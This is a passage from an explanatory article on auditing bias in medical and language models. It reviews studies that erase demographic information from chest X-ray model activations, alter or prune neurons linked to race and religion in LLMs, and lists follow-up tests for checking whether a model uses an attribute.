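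Askari and Golnari found that removing linear information can narrow the gap in errors between age groups at fixed thresholds. They erased sex, race and age together from CheXpert activations, then trained small neural networks to detect disease. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model classifies as healthy. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with the image model BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO.

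The evidence for race was inconclusive. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval included zero. With RAD-DINO, the gap barely changed. Neural networks could still identify sex from the erased RAD-DINO activations with an AUC of 0.994, so these experiments show only the effect of removing the linear part of the information about an attribute.

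An influential earlier study, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), had linked encoding to unfairness more broadly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained many chest X-ray networks with different settings and compared how well each encoded an attribute with how unequal its error rates were. They report correlations between the two measures ranging from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and the label "no finding". Networks that encoded the least information about the attributes also tended to be fairer on data from other hospitals than networks chosen for the smallest gap in error rates on the original data.

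Yang and colleagues caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it. They correlate encoding with fairness across whole networks, so a training setting could affect both without one causing the other.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues had already tried a more direct test in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022). They added an output that predicted age, then varied the training to make the shared layers encode more or less information about age. They trained 125 networks this way to detect fluid around the lungs, then repeated the experiment on altered training data.

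| Training data | Rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| Patients with fluid about 11 years older on average | 0.67 |
| Ages balanced | Not significant |

Among networks that encoded age equally strongly and could predict it to within about nine years, those trained on balanced data had an average performance disparity of 1.6 per cent per decade of age. The disparity was 47 per cent per decade for those trained on the data with the 11-year difference. Brown and colleagues also studied a skin-disease model that encoded age and missed acne more often in older patients. Changing how much age information the model encoded had no clear effect on that disparity, so something else was probably responsible.

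Removing an attribute completely can also create unfairness. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that a model whose activations are independent of sex must give the same share of women and men a positive result. If 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have a disease, such a model's error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 per cent.

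In one experiment on Dutch tabular data, pushing activations towards independence from the sensitive attribute raised the difference in error rates between groups, measured among people with the same true outcome, from 0.05 to 0.31. Seeking independence only within each outcome lowered the difference to 0.03. On X-rays with fluid in the lungs, both approaches reduced it, from 0.10 to 0.05 and 0.02 respectively, although probes could still partly recover sex. Parikh and colleagues still regard unnecessarily strong encoding as a risk, and every model they trained in the ordinary way had it. Flagging a dimension therefore gives an auditor reason to check the model's errors, but doesn't justify deleting the dimension.

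### Changing neurons in language models

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an attribute by changing neurons and observing the output. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) did this for race in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, using Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a linear probe for race and searched the last four layers for neurons whose output vectors pointed in the probe's direction. From these, they selected the neurons that promoted words associated with the relevant racial group, such as "Asian" or "Chinese".

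The models then had to identify a patient's race from sentences in clinical notes that mentioned the patient's language or country. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Hu and colleagues made the relevant neurons' activations negative, at five times their original size.

Among the misclassified sentences, changing neurons linked to explicit racial terms eliminated each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen then answered correctly every time, Llama about 80 per cent of the time and Mistral 75 per cent. The Qwen and Mistral figures are based on only 27 and 16 errors of the most common type. Changing neurons linked to countries and languages worked less well and left some of the bias. Stronger changes made the models less stable, and at 20 times the original size, 63 per cent of Qwen's answers named none of the listed groups.

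This shows that the neurons can change the answer, but not that they caused the original errors. In Llama, the neurons for explicit Asian terms already had negative activations on average when the model wrongly answered "Asian". They were therefore already making that answer less likely, and the intervention strengthened this effect. The task was also to name a race, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same neurons affect a diagnosis.

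In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) selected neurons in a way much closer to a per-dimension test. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one demographic word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and measured how much each neuron's average activation changed. They ranked neurons by the absolute size of the change and zeroed the top 1 to 40.

The table gives the bias scores for religion from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. A positive score means that the model favours stereotyped answers. In ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information to choose a person.

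| Model | Neurons set to zero | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Removing neurons sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it, while the smaller model kept an average of 99.5 per cent of its performance on general tests. Some of the changes could be noise. The scores on ambiguous questions are all consistent with a set of 600 questions. If the set was that size, five changed answers could account for the fall from 5.33 to 3.67 per cent.

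Martra and colleagues suggest that their list mixes neurons that increase bias with neurons that suppress it. The colours-and-shapes example shows how this can happen. Setting the dependent dimension X₁ to zero changes the output from 2C to C − S, which introduces a shape bias that the model did not have. Distance correlation also has no sign, so a list from the maximum test would have the same weakness.

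Removing too few neurons can make an attribute look unused. Setting only the highest-ranked religion neuron to zero barely changed the smaller model's scores, and the model produced exactly the same text for five of nine test prompts. Martra and colleagues infer that other neurons compensated for the missing one.

### Relying on an attribute that no test flagged

A model can also use an attribute that a per-dimension test fails to detect. In the evenly spread layer from the power calculations, the maximum test usually misses sex with 1,000 patients, but an output layer with suitable weights would still separate women's and men's average scores by two standard deviations.

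In the XOR example, more patients would not help. If the model reported disease when X₁ + X₂ was above 1.5, it would do so for half of the men and none of the women. The weighted sum of mean differences would also miss this disparity, because men and women have the same average score. Comparing how often the model reports disease in each group would reveal it.

Real activations contain information that such a model could use. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear part of each attribute, a small neural network still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. When they erased five attributes nonlinearly, sex and race still had the smallest effects on disease detection, about a fifth of the effect of heart failure. This is some reassurance about the classifiers they tested, but a fine-tuned network could learn to use the remaining information.

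### Choosing a follow-up

The follow-up should depend on the type of model and on what the scan found.

| Result | Follow-up | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged dimensions in an image model | Ablation: remove the attribute's effect from all dimensions together and keep the later layers fixed | Predictions change more than after random edits of the same size |
| Flagged neurons in a language model | Counterfactual inputs: change only the demographic word, then restore the flagged neurons' earlier activations | The answer changes with the word, and restoring the neurons reverses the change |
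| Nothing flagged | Subgroup error rates among people with the same true outcome | Error rates differ, which justifies further tests |
| Unequal error rates | Match the groups on age and disease rates, then vary the encoding during training | The gap remains after matching and shrinks as encoding weakens |

The later layers need to stay fixed during an ablation because a retrained classifier may learn to use a substitute for what was removed. Removing the attribute's effect avoids the error caused by deleting X₁. Subtracting S from X₁ and adding it to X₂ leaves C in both dimensions, so the output stays at 2C, which correctly indicates that the model did not use shape.

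Counterfactual inputs are much easier to make for text than for X-rays. Parikh and colleagues point out that changing a patient's sex could also change anatomy and the way a disease appears. The result therefore depends on what the researcher holds constant. A chest drain is a more suitable target because a researcher could remove the tube from the image without changing the lungs.

Matching the groups can change the conclusion. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all patients and found that their CheXpert model wrongly labelled 23 per cent of scans from Black patients as "no finding", compared with 20 per cent for White patients. The difference disappeared after they resampled the test data to balance race, age and disease rates. For fluid around the lungs, the model detected 71 per cent of cases in Black patients and 77 per cent in White patients, and the gap remained after resampling,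 at 72 and 78 per cent. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, and suggested that errors in the diagnostic labels could contribute to such gaps.
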